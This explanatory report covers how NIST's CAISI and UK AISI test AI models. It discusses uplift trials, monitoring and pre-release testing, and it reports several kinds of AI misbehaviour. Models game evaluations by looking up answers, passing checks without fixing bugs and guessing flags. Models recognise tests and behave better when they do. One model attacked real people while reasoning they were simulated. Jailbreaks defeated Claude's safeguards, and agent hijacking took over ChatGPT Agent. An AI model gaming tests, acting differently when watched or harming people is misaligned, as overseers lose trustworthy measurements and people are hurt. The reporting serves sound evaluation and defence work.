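In late 2025, CAISI searched its old test logs and found that some models had received credit for tasks they had not really done. NIST calls this evaluation cheating, which happens when a model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the test works. A model can do this without breaking a stated rule. NIST's *AI models can cheat on evaluations* explains that a measurement goes wrong whenever a solution defeats the evaluator's purpose, regardless of what the model "understood".

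CAISI divides cheating into two kinds. In solution contamination, the model gets information that reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* describes specific cases.

| Benchmark and task | What some models did | Successful cases found | Minimum share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: solve hacking puzzles | Looked up answers online | GPT-5, three; o3, one | 0.3% |
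| SWE-bench Verified: fix real software bugs | Read a newer version of the code | o3, two | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fix real software bugs | Passed the checks without properly fixing the bug | o4-mini, five | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version: exploit a known software flaw | Caused the required effect without using that flaw | At least five models, on several of 15 tasks | 4.8% |

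NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how CAISI reviewed more logs than people could read. It had several AI models score each log for signs of cheating, then combined their scores. People confirmed every case of successful cheating in the table, but the review may have missed others, so the percentages are minimums.

Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the secret answer to at least one Cybench puzzle instead of solving it, and some did so in most of their attempts. None of the guesses was right, so the scores alone would not have shown this behavior.

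Most of the percentages are small, but unlike the sampling error in the housing example, which can raise or lower a score and shrinks as the test gets longer, successful cheating only raises scores, and a longer test with the same loopholes does not reduce it. Cheating also distorts comparisons, since a model that does the task as intended can score lower than one that cheats. On CVE-Bench, cheating added at least 4.8 percentage points to the overall success rate, more than many of the gaps people cite when they call one model better than another.

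Other evaluators had already found larger effects. The testing company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers. When it blocked the site that hosted many of the answers, the models' performance fell by about 15%. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

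More recent evidence is mixed. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* covers a 2026 study of cybersecurity tests by UK AISI, in which the models rarely admitted to cheating. UK AISI, too, treats its counts as minimums. On 6 December 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks. That would be good news if the models behave the same way when nobody is testing them.

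CAISI has changed its own tests in response. Its coding tests now run offline, and its cybersecurity tests allow only software installation and approved websites. It also rewrote its instructions, some of which had been unclear. For instance, it had never told the models that they could not look up answers to the Cybench puzzles. CAISI recommends that evaluators enforce such rules by checking transcripts and discarding or failing any run that breaks them. It also recommends that they consider additional checks that the model cannot see.

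An offline test may understate what an agent can do in practice, because programmers use the internet at work. When testing for dangerous capabilities, underestimating them is more harmful than overestimating them, so CAISI's compromise on cybersecurity is sensible. The list of approved sites will need regular review, though, as models use the sites in new ways.

### Keeping the test data hidden

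Test questions can also end up in a model's training data, because developers train models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, where benchmarks are often published. The model may then reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out.

In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary program that tests models on data their developers never see. Data providers supply an unpublished dataset and a task, and learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data. If NIST accepted its task, a hospital with private records could use the program to find a suitable model without giving the records to any AI company.

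The first three tasks involve analyzing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. None tests for dangerous capabilities or misaligned behavior. The program is also very small so far. In its road map, NIST (2026) reported results from one model at launch and set out four undated phases of growth towards hundreds of tests. NIST will publish each model's scores by name, with measures of uncertainty. A bad result can therefore embarrass a company but has no other consequence.

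NIST's *AITE FAQ* warns against expecting results on so few tasks to carry over to new ones. In AI 800-3's terms, AITE can report benchmark accuracy today and might support claims about generalized accuracy once it has many more datasets.

Secrecy makes a test harder for outsiders to check, because they cannot find errors in an answer key they cannot see. By contrast, public logs for SWE-bench Verified let users later assess how much a known loophole had affected the leaderboard. When data is hidden, readers have to rely on NIST to do that kind of checking. A neutral public agency is a better choice for this than a company that sells models. As a compromise for benchmarks in general, CAISI suggests publishing a representative subset of the material and holding back the rest.

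### When a model recognizes the test

Hidden data prevents a model from knowing the answers in advance, but the model may still work out that it is being tested. This matters most for alignment tests, where the tester wants to know how a model behaves when it believes its actions are real. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

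Considering the possibility is not the same as acting on it. But the figure makes good behavior in the test much harder to interpret. Suppose a tester runs 100 scenarios and sees no bad behavior in any of them. The highest true rate r that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, comes from solving:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

With n = 100, r is about 3%. Now suppose that in 96 of the scenarios the model considers that it may be in a test, and that it always behaves well when it does. Only the other four scenarios provide evidence about how it behaves at other times, and with n = 4, r is about 53%. The recorded score of 100 out of 100, which would otherwise be strong evidence of good behavior, then provides almost none.

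That is the worst case, and whether it applies depends on how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test. The evidence is recent and mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The experiment covers one task, and peralice spent only a couple of days on it and calls it very tentative. It is still a reason to be careful with reports that the newest models cheat less, because part of the improvement could come from better recognition of tests.

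OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect. Telling it what the test was for changed the success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect purposes moving the rate in opposite directions. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose.

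The two results are compatible. The line in peralice's experiment mentioned agent behavior, so it strongly hinted to the model both that it was being tested and what the test was for. Both results suggest that evaluators need to measure not only how often a model mentions being tested, but also what it takes the test to be about and how its behavior changes as a result.

Developers do not always publish that information. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined the system card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic's reviewers linked the model's internal recognition of a test to a specific choice it made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But the system card gives little indication of whether that recognition made the choices better or worse, so a reader cannot tell how far to discount the rest of the results.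 Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of their US rivals within a few months.

Bad behavior in a test remains informative even if the model treats the situation as unreal. UK AISI's researchers reached this view after Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A model that wrongly concludes that a test is a simulation could make the same mistake in real use, so the researchers advise evaluators to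 treat such behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure.

Evaluators can reduce the uncertainty about good behavior by running the same scenario with and without hints that it is a test, as peralice did, and reporting both rates. OpenAI's comparison with real use is more convincing because it does not depend on how well testers can imitate real use. But it requires records of real use, most of which belong to developers and their customers, so CAISI could repeat the comparison only for companies that agreed to share those records.

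## Guidance on tests with human participants and on systems in use

A benchmark score measures how a model performs alone, but most models are used by people. In the state housing agency example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 eligibility questions correctly and the staff get 85 right unaided. The staff could do worse with the model than without it. If they wrongly overruled ten of its correct answers and fixed only two of its ten mistakes, they would get 82 right.

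The same gap matters for dangerous capabilities. A model that scores well on hacking puzzles may not help a beginner who doesn't know what to ask, while one with a mediocre score might help the same beginner a great deal by explaining error messages. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, CAISI's draft AI 800-2 describes automated benchmarks as less effective when people take part in the task, or when the task is subjective or keeps changing.

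A test before release cannot show how a system behaves once large numbers of people use it for purposes the testers never considered, so someone has to monitor it in use.

### Designing an uplift study

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. NAAIMES defines human uplift studies as comparing AI use with a "status quo", such as using the internet. It lists them separately from propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a system is to behave in a certain way.

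On 24 November 2026, CAISI released a draft guide to these studies, NIST SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. The public can comment on the draft until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Like CAISI's other guides, this one does not require anyone to run a study.

Many uplift studies are randomized controlled trials. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI, so that the two groups have similar skills and motivation on average. If one group does better by more than luck can explain, the AI is the likely cause.

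A developer might want to know whether its new model helps people with basic programming skills break into computer networks. It could recruit 120 such people, give 60 of them the model, and give everyone two days to break into a practice network. Several choices in any trial of this kind can change the answer.

The participants should resemble the people the developer is worried about. Experts might succeed without help and complete novices might fail even with it, so a trial on either group could miss a large uplift among people in between. Someone who has rarely used a chatbot will also get less out of the model than a criminal who has practiced for months, though some training before the trial would narrow that gap.

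The comparison group needs the tools that people would otherwise have, which by late 2026 could reasonably include older AI models. As with marginal risk in AI 800-1, that baseline rises with each release, so a second comparison group with only a search engine would be useful. For example, a new model might raise the success rate by 15 percentage points over a search engine but by only two over last year's model.

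The developer also has to keep the comparison group away from the new model. If a fifth of that group secretly used it and did as well as the people given access, the group's success rate would rise from, say, 15% to 18%, and the measured uplift would shrink by three points.

The task has to stand in for the real crime, since nobody can ethically ask volunteers to attack a hospital. It may also represent only one step of the crime. If an attack takes three independent steps and the AI doubles the chance of success on each from 15% to 30%, the chance of completing all three rises from 0.3% to 2.7%, an eightfold increase. If the AI helps with only one step, the overall chance doubles. A developer can therefore learn little about the danger of the whole attack from a trial of a single step unless they also know how the model affects the other steps.

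As outcomes, the developer could record whether each person breaks in, how long it takes, and how far those who don't break in get. Partial progress is informative when few people finish. Graders should not know who had the model. The developer should choose the main outcome before seeing any results, or it could pick whichever one looks best.

The trial can run with the model's safeguards on, to measure what an ordinary customer could do, or off, to approximate what someone could do after defeating the safeguards or stealing the model's weights. A developer that tested only the protected version would not know how much more people could do if the safeguards failed.

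The report should name the model version, the tools and the training that participants received, and it should count everyone who started. Suppose 18 of the 60 people with the model succeed and 12 give up. Counting only the 48 who finished would raise the reported success rate from 30% to 38%.

### What a small trial can show

In the invented trial, 18 of the 60 people with the model break in (30%), against nine of the 60 without it (15%). The estimated uplift is 15 percentage points. For a difference between two groups, the standard error combines the uncertainty in each:

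standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70 / 60 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 60) = 0.075

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from roughly 0 to 30 points. The model may have made almost no difference or tripled the success rate. The result is also fragile, because one more success in the comparison group would have shifted the interval to about −2 to 28.

A decision-maker could conclude that the model probably helps people like these with this task, and that the best single estimate of the uplift is 15 points. The true uplift could still be negligible or very large. With 240 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 8 to 22 points, which would at least rule out a negligible effect.

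Small trials are even less useful for showing that a model is safe. Suppose 12 people with the model had succeeded instead of 18. The estimated uplift would be five points, with an interval from about −9 to 19. The developer could truthfully report "no statistically significant uplift", even though the data would be compatible with the model more than doubling the success rate. Even if the true uplift is 15 points, a trial with 60 people per group has only about an even chance of producing an interval that excludes zero.

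The size of trial a developer wants therefore depends on how it plans to act on the result. If it has promised extra safeguards only when uplift is statistically significant, a small trial works in its favor, because small trials often miss real effects. If it has promised them unless the top of the interval is below, say, ten points, it has a reason to pay for a larger trial, because a small one is more likely to trigger the safeguards. The second rule makes more sense for severe harms. It will sometimes require safeguards on a harmless model, but the developer can reduce that risk by recruiting more people.

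### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has run its own tests with human participants in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) program. The pilot measured how well chatbots handled everyday requests and people trying to make them fail. It had no comparison group without AI, so it did not measure uplift.

Participants had to provide a chatbot and let NIST connect to it. *Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) required each chatbot to go through three levels of testing. In model testing, NIST sent a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the chatbot break the rules for its task. In field testing, people used it much as they might at home and then filled in a questionnaire. The tests used three scenarios, each a harmless substitute for a more serious risk.

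| Scenario | What field testers wanted | What red teamers tried to get | Risk it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Information about a series without plot spoilers | Spoilers, or a refusal to give harmless information | Leaks of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | A meal that suits their diet | Recipes with prohibited ingredients | Failures of personalization, such as harmful bias |
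| Pathfinder | A travel plan | Invented places or impossible routes, such as driving from San Diego to Honolulu | False information that a model states confidently |

The substitutes make testing safe and cheap, but they are weak evidence about the risks they represent. Developers put far more effort into stopping a model from explaining how to make a weapon than into stopping it from revealing how *Friends* ends, so a chatbot could fail the television test and still reliably withhold dangerous information.

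NIST (2025) reports that seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations in the pilot. One question was whether the chatbot had broken a rule, either by giving prohibited information or by withholding permitted information. The annotators answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times. In a smaller, calibrated set of answers, they found violations in 49 of 267, or 18%. These figures include conversations in which red teamers were trying to cause failures, so ordinary users may not see violations as often. The 111 undecided answers also show that conversations can be hard to grade, even on a simple subject such as dinner.

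NIST combined the annotations and questionnaires into a score from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. It published three examples without naming the products.

| | Application A (travel) | Application B (television) | Application C (meals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

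NIST warns against comparing the three applications because they did different tasks. Comparing the levels within each column is more useful. On the fixed prompts alone, application B would have looked less risky than it did with field testers, and application C would have looked much riskier. In all three examples the overall score equals the highest of the three levels, which is cautious but lets one unusual test determine the result. The meal-planning score came from only eight fixed prompts, one of which asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better".

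The questionnaires help explain application B's result. Field testers gave it a risk score of 0 for revealing spoilers, but a risk score of 5 for how helpful and complete its answers were. It may have kept the plot secret partly by saying too little. Someone who has not seen a series also cannot always recognize a spoiler, so the 0 may understate the risk.

In November 2025, NIST was still developing the program. It planned to measure the uncertainty in the scores, cover a wider range of situations and consider giving some answers more weight than others. It also intended to match the questions to its measurement goals while designing the test. In the pilot, it had done this after the testing, which makes it possible to choose the evidence after seeing the results.

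### The four stages of a TEVV-Athlon

In August 2026, NIST published a draft of a more general method for combining different kinds of tests, NIST AI 200-2. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces the draft, which any organization can use to design an assessment of its own AI system. The comment period closed on 6 October.

*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the method's four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". The organization puts its system through a set of Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks related to whatever the organization wants to measure.

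Here is how the housing agency might use it:

1. Articulate and organize. The agency writes down what it needs to know, which is whether staff make fewer mistakes with the model and whether they work at least as fast.
2. Define and construct. It chooses accuracy, speed and staff reliance on the model as its Blocks. For Events, it plans a benchmark of 100 questions, a trial in which staff redo old cases with known answers, and a month of use in one office. Its Tools are a questionnaire and software that records when staff overrule the model.
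3. Apply and measure. The model gets 90 questions right on the benchmark. In the trial, staff get 85% of cases right alone and 82% with the model. The records show that they often overrule it on questions about income.
4. Synthesize and interrogate. The agency asks what explains the gap. Staff say in the questionnaire that they distrust answers that do not cite a rule. The agency has the supplier add citations and repeats the trial before deciding whether to buy.

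With the benchmark alone, the agency would have bought the model. The trial exposed the problem, and the records and questionnaire suggested a remedy.

NIST has observed elsewhere that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured. Starting with objectives should help. Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, also welcomes the lack of a standard list of tests that every system must pass. He points to the draft's discussion of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being useful once people make it their target. A supplier that tunes its model to a well-known benchmark can raise the score without making the model better at a customer's work.

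As with the AI RMF, the drawback of this flexibility is that an organization can set itself easy objectives. The problem is greater when a supplier designs the assessment to impress buyers than when a buyer designs it for its own use. A buyer that receives a supplier's TEVV-Athlon should compare the objectives from the first stage with its own before looking at any scores.

### Gaps in monitoring after release

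CAISI's main publication on systems in use is NIST AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a survey of what makes monitoring difficult. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) count any measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation as monitoring. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They sorted their findings into six categories.

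| Category | What it tracks | One difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Correct answers to compare with its outputs are often late, expensive or missing |
| Operations | Whether the service runs consistently | Logs are scattered across many machines and suppliers |
| Human factors | How people and the system affect each other | Little is known about what users intend or how their behavior changes |
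| Security | Attacks and misuse | Deceptive behavior by the system is hard to detect |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and policies | Few organizations track breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Effects on many people | The effects of models that anyone can download are hard to trace |

Some difficulties affect all six categories. Workshop participants wanted trusted standards for monitoring and were often unsure what to measure, or what to do after finding a problem. A developer also may not know how customers use its model, and customers cannot see how the developer trained it. Some employees use AI through personal accounts that their employer does not know about.

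Monitors can miss a problem if they lack access to information. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. An outside monitor who sees only a model's answers may be in a similar position to that team.

Detailed logs of how people use a system make failures easier to investigate but can reduce users' privacy. Even without a name, the times and details of someone's activity can reveal who they are. Summaries protect users better but can hide rare failures, which are often the most important ones for safety.

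User feedback can also be biased. Workshop participants warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Applicants whom the housing agency wrongly turned down have a reason to complain, but those it wrongly approved do not. If the agency relied on complaints, its model could end up approving too many people while appearing to improve.

Human factors made up a larger share of workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject. They also discuss the concern that a system might behave differently when it detects monitoring. This concern makes monitoring in real use a weaker remedy for models that recognize tests. Monitoring still has value, because a system that cannot tell when it is being watched has less opportunity to adapt.

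Companies have limited incentives to fix these problems. Monitoring costs money, competitors may skip it, and a company that reports its own failures may invite lawsuits. A developer might also have to accept a slightly less capable model or higher computing costs to keep an agent's reasoning readable enough to monitor.

AI 800-4 records what experts said and wrote. It does not measure how common each gap is or recommend how to close it, and its workshops took place more than a year and a half ago. At least some of the gaps remain, however. NIST's November 2026 report on its workshop about AI incidents still listed monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work.

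### Slow studies and fast releases

A benchmark can run overnight, but a trial with people can easily take months because researchers have to design the task, recruit participants, get ethical approval, run the sessions and grade the results. A participant at a CAISI workshop complained that an organization can take months to clear even studies that are exempt from the usual rules on human subjects.

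Models change faster than that. According to NIST, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days later. A trial that began when GLM-5.2 came out could easily have produced results only after GLM-5.3 had replaced it.

An outdated trial can still be useful if it found a large uplift. A newer, more capable model will probably help people at least as much, unless its safeguards are better, so the developer has no reason to wait for another trial before acting. A finding of little uplift goes out of date much sooner, because the next model may have capabilities that the tested one lacked.

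Preparation can shorten the delay. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners about the problems of uplift studies and possible solutions. The solutions include shared libraries of standard tasks and testing infrastructure with tracked versions. Researchers would then not have to invent a task for each model, and they could tell whether a change in results came from the model or the test. They would still need a new comparison group from time to time, as the tools available to everyone improve.

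Larger trials also cost more. In the invented hacking trial, paying 120 people $300 a day for two days would cost $72,000. Halving the width of the confidence interval would take four times as many people, which would raise the total to $288,000, not counting staff and the practice network. A frontier developer could afford that for its most serious risks, but a small company could not afford it for every product. Cheap benchmarks can help decide which models need a trial, if the threshold is low enough to catch models that help people more than would be expected from their scores.

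The studies whose results would matter most also raise the hardest ethical problems. A realistic trial of weapons-related tasks could teach participants something dangerous, and publishing the full methods could spread that knowledge further. Researchers can use harmless substitutes, screen participants and restrict sensitive details, but each of these steps makes the study less realistic or harder for outsiders to check.

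Studies of ordinary work mainly raise questions of privacy and trade secrets. In March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software that lets outsiders analyze data without the owner handing it over. NIST expects the work to inform guidance on measuring how much AI raises productivity. With such software, an employer could let researchers compare the output of teams with and without AI while keeping the records to itself. This approach suits workplaces because the records already exist, whereas the developer in the hacking trial would still have to recruit its 120 volunteers.

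## Testing American models before release

CAISI can test an American company's model before release only if the company provides it. Five companies have agreed to do this. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. It has published detailed reports on only two American models it tested before release, both in 2024.

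### What the companies agreed to

The 2024 agreements are memorandums of understanding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, they set out how the center would receive each company's major new models before and after public release. The center and the companies would also study how to measure and reduce risks. The center planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

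The 2026 agreements put more emphasis on national security. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, developers often supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities. NIST renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce secretary's instructions and the AI Action Plan.

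Neither announcement sets a deadline for handing over a model, a minimum testing time or a penalty for withholding a model, and neither gives CAISI a say in whether a company releases its model. NIST describes any resulting improvements as "voluntary", so a company that learns of a serious flaw can release the model anyway, and the announcements mention no duty to tell the public. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed without explanation the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

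Testing also benefits the companies, because the government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can reproduce. It can use these to judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen would help someone build a weapon.

UK AISI's agreements are also voluntary, and its access to models can easily lapse. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release. Only selected US organizations had access to the model at the time, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. UK AISI did test a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2.

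### The 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), and UK AISI jointly tested two American models before release. One US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report covers an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. A second US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report covers o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. Both models are long out of date, but the reports are still the best public record of what the center's pre-deployment tests involve.

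The institutes had access to each model for a limited period, ran separate tests and gave the developer their initial findings before release. Staff first tried the model on a practice set of tasks and fixed any faults in the setup that were limiting its performance, then ran the full set. In many tasks the model worked as an agent in an isolated computer environment, where it could run commands, write files and see the results before choosing its next step.

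The institutes tested both models on biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They also tried to defeat Claude's safeguards. They compared each model with earlier ones, and the table gives some of the results.

| Model | Test | Score | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40 public hacking puzzles (US) | 32.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Hacking tasks at "apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 29% |
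| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% |
| o1 | 40 public hacking puzzles, ten attempts each (US) | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | Hacking tasks at "technical non-expert" level (UK) | 79% | 90% |
| o1 | Hacking tasks at "apprentice" level (UK) | 46% | 46% |

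The 57% is an average improvement, on a scale where 0% means the agent made no improvement and 100% means it matched the best improvement people had made. The other scores are success rates.

Most of the gaps between the models' scores are small for tests of this size. Claude solved 13 of 40 puzzles (32.5%) and the comparison model solved 14 (35%). OpenAI's o1 solved 18, four more than the comparison model. The success rates alone do not show whether luck could explain that lead, because that depends on how many puzzles only one of the two models solved.

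The test setup also affected the scores. In the first report, the highest score at the apprentice level was Claude's 36%. In the second, the best comparison model scored 46%, although all four comparison models were also included in the first exercise. UK AISI may have allowed more attempts or used better agent software the second time, or it may not have run every model on these tasks in the first exercise. A reader comparing the two reports could therefore mistake a change in the test for progress in AI.

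The institutes gave other reasons to think the scores were too low. They spent far less on each task than hiring a person would have cost, and users with more time would probably find better ways to work with the model. The early version of o1 also had trouble using tools and formatting its output. Staff adapted their software to help, but a version better suited to tools might have scored higher.

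The center tested Claude's biology abilities with LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. Working alone, Claude did significantly worse than human experts in every category tested except reading tables from research papers. With software for analyzing DNA and protein sequences, it beat the experts on questions about those sequences, an ability that a test without the software would have missed. UK AISI also tested Claude's abilities in biology but did not publish its findings.

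The tests of Claude's safeguards had the worst results. The center tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and they worked in most cases. UK AISI used public and private jailbreaks and routinely got past the safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* notes that other companies' models had the same weakness and that developers may have further defenses against misuse.

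Anthropic went ahead with the release. The published evidence gave it a reasonable defense. The model was not much better at hacking than models already on the market, so weak safeguards added little danger. That argument weakens as models become more capable. NIST's summary does not list any changes Anthropic made because of the tests.

Both reports warn readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model is "safe or appropriate for release". The center measured both models' abilities and Claude's safeguards, but it did not set a threshold for passing or failing. Neither exercise included a separate test of alignment.

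### Security testing in 2025

The clearest case of a company changing a product because of CAISI's work came in July 2025 and involved ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could use a computer and websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI got early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released version.

The team found two previously unknown security flaws. They looked harmless at first because other protections kept attackers from exploiting them. CAISI then combined the flaws with agent hijacking and bypassed those protections in about half of its attempts. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the agent's session and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

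A specialist in ordinary software might have dismissed the two flaws, and a benchmark of the model's resistance to hijacking would not have included them. CAISI found the attack because its team knew both ordinary software and model hijacking. In *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026), software security specialist Rob van der Veer advises testing models but designing the systems around them on the assumption that the model can still fail.

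CAISI had access before the launch, but it found the flaws when people were already using the product. OpenAI concluded that ongoing work with testers can be more valuable than a single evaluation before release.

UK AISI spent longer on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May 2025, it repeatedly tested prototypes, and OpenAI strengthened them after each round. The two teams met roughly every week through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI could use versions of the models without some of their usual restrictions and could read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitored conversations. OpenAI also switched off the account bans that would have stopped a real attacker. This access allowed UK AISI to find weaknesses that an outsider would have struggled to find.

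UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI corrected product settings, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some of the filters that detect dangerous requests. UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding an attack that worked across the whole system took advanced techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the attacker before they found one.

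Anthropic gave the two institutes access at several stages of a model's development, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). eWeek reported that the institutes worked with early safeguards and internal security information, and that Anthropic changed its defenses in response to their findings.

NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the work in three short paragraphs and refers readers to the companies' blogs for details. OpenAI's account is unusually specific, with a success rate and a repair time, but the company chose what to include and did not report whether CAISI attacked the product again after the repair.

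### What stopped being published

Since June 2026, the center has released assessments of three Chinese models, guidance on agent incidents and a draft on uplift studies, according to NIST's list of the center's news. An Associated Press (AP) report of 8 November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), was therefore too broad in saying that the center had "stopped publishing its research".

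On 9 June, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while the government carried out the President's 2 June order on frontier AI. CAISI would continue testing models internally. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to a summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The instruction came amid concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

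| Kind of publication | Before the June 2026 pause | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed reports on unreleased American models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, late 2024 | None |
| Assessments of Chinese models | Several, most recently DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 |
| Findings on Chinese models' political content | Included in some assessments | Missing from the latest ones by August, according to a congressman's letter |
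| Guidance on testing and security | AI 800-2, AI 800-3 and AI 800-4, among others | Incident guidance in October, draft on uplift studies in November |

The center was publishing reports on Chinese models again by July, about a month after the pause. By the time of the June pause, it had not published a detailed report on an unreleased American model for about 18 months, even though it was testing such models regularly. The pause made this gap in publication official and harder to end.

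Some results for American models still come out indirectly. The center's posts on cheating in tests, for example, named several OpenAI models. CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 ranks its hacking ability below that of the American models Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and about level with that of Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. UK AISI and CAISI also published a joint exercise on Kimi K3 in July 2026, with leading American models as the comparison. These figures describe models that customers could already use, so they don't show what testers found before release.

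Company reports do not show what CAISI's tests found. Transformer points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. Outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI found nothing new or found things that the companies or the government kept private.

Testers have good reasons to keep some results private. Publishing that a model is especially good at one step of an attack would show criminals which model to use, and companies may share more with testers who keep their secrets. But the 2025 work shows that a company can describe a flaw in general terms after fixing it. CAISI could do the same for American models by publishing what it tested, how long it had for testing, how serious the findings were and whether the developer had fixed them.

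Publishing only on Chinese models also misleads readers. In its 2024 tests, the center got past an American model's safeguards most of the time. If it now reports similar weaknesses only in foreign models, a buyer could easily conclude that American models don't have them.

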